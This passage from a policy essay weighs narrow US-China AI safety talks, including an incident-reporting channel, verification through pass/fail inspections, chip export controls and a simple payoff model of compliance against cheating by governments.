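Supporters of small steps argue that nothing larger is feasible. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises, work on shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander favor even narrower talks, which would remain a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

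The payoff model supports part of this case. Inspectors make mistakes, and a false accusation can end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If that happens one time in five, the average value of complying falls from 3 points to 2.6, and the chance of catching a cheat must rise from 33% to about 47% to deter cheating. A working channel could clear up false alarms before they ended the agreement. Meetings can also change what each government expects the other to do, and those expectations decide the outcome whenever restraint and racing are both stable.

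Sceptics say leaders can present a dialogue as progress while their companies carry on as before. Chatham House, a London research institute, judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable for both countries at present". It says the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis has made inaction more damaging than cooperation.

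Both obstacles are real but may not be permanent. American rules would burden only American companies, whereas a treaty would also bind their Chinese competitors, so if the American government decided to restrain its developers, it would have a reason to want a treaty. Secrecy is less of a concern for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but Beijing could still object to letting foreigners see unreleased models or how developers train them. The proposals for inspections that reveal only "pass" or "fail" are meant to address that objection.

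Neither government has offered real limits, which weakens the argument that narrow agreements replace them. The incident channel has not yet displaced a better deal, but it could make one less likely if a future president or legislature believed that the problem was under control. A useful agreement would require each side to take steps that it could otherwise avoid and that the other could see, such as reporting an agreed type of incident within 24 hours or taking part in a joint exercise. The incident channel could develop in that direction, but the Shenzhen statement has no such mechanism.

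Keeping chips out of the talks protects a technical exchange from a wider dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that this dispute was still unresolved in November. But access to chips is among the things China most wants from the United States, so American negotiators who cannot discuss it have little to offer in return for limits or inspections. If they did offer more chips, they would give China the means to race before knowing whether it would hold back. One way to reduce this risk is to release chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once. The administration instead tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

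Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. At that meeting, they could publish a joint definition of a reportable incident without limiting any company or inspecting any laboratory.
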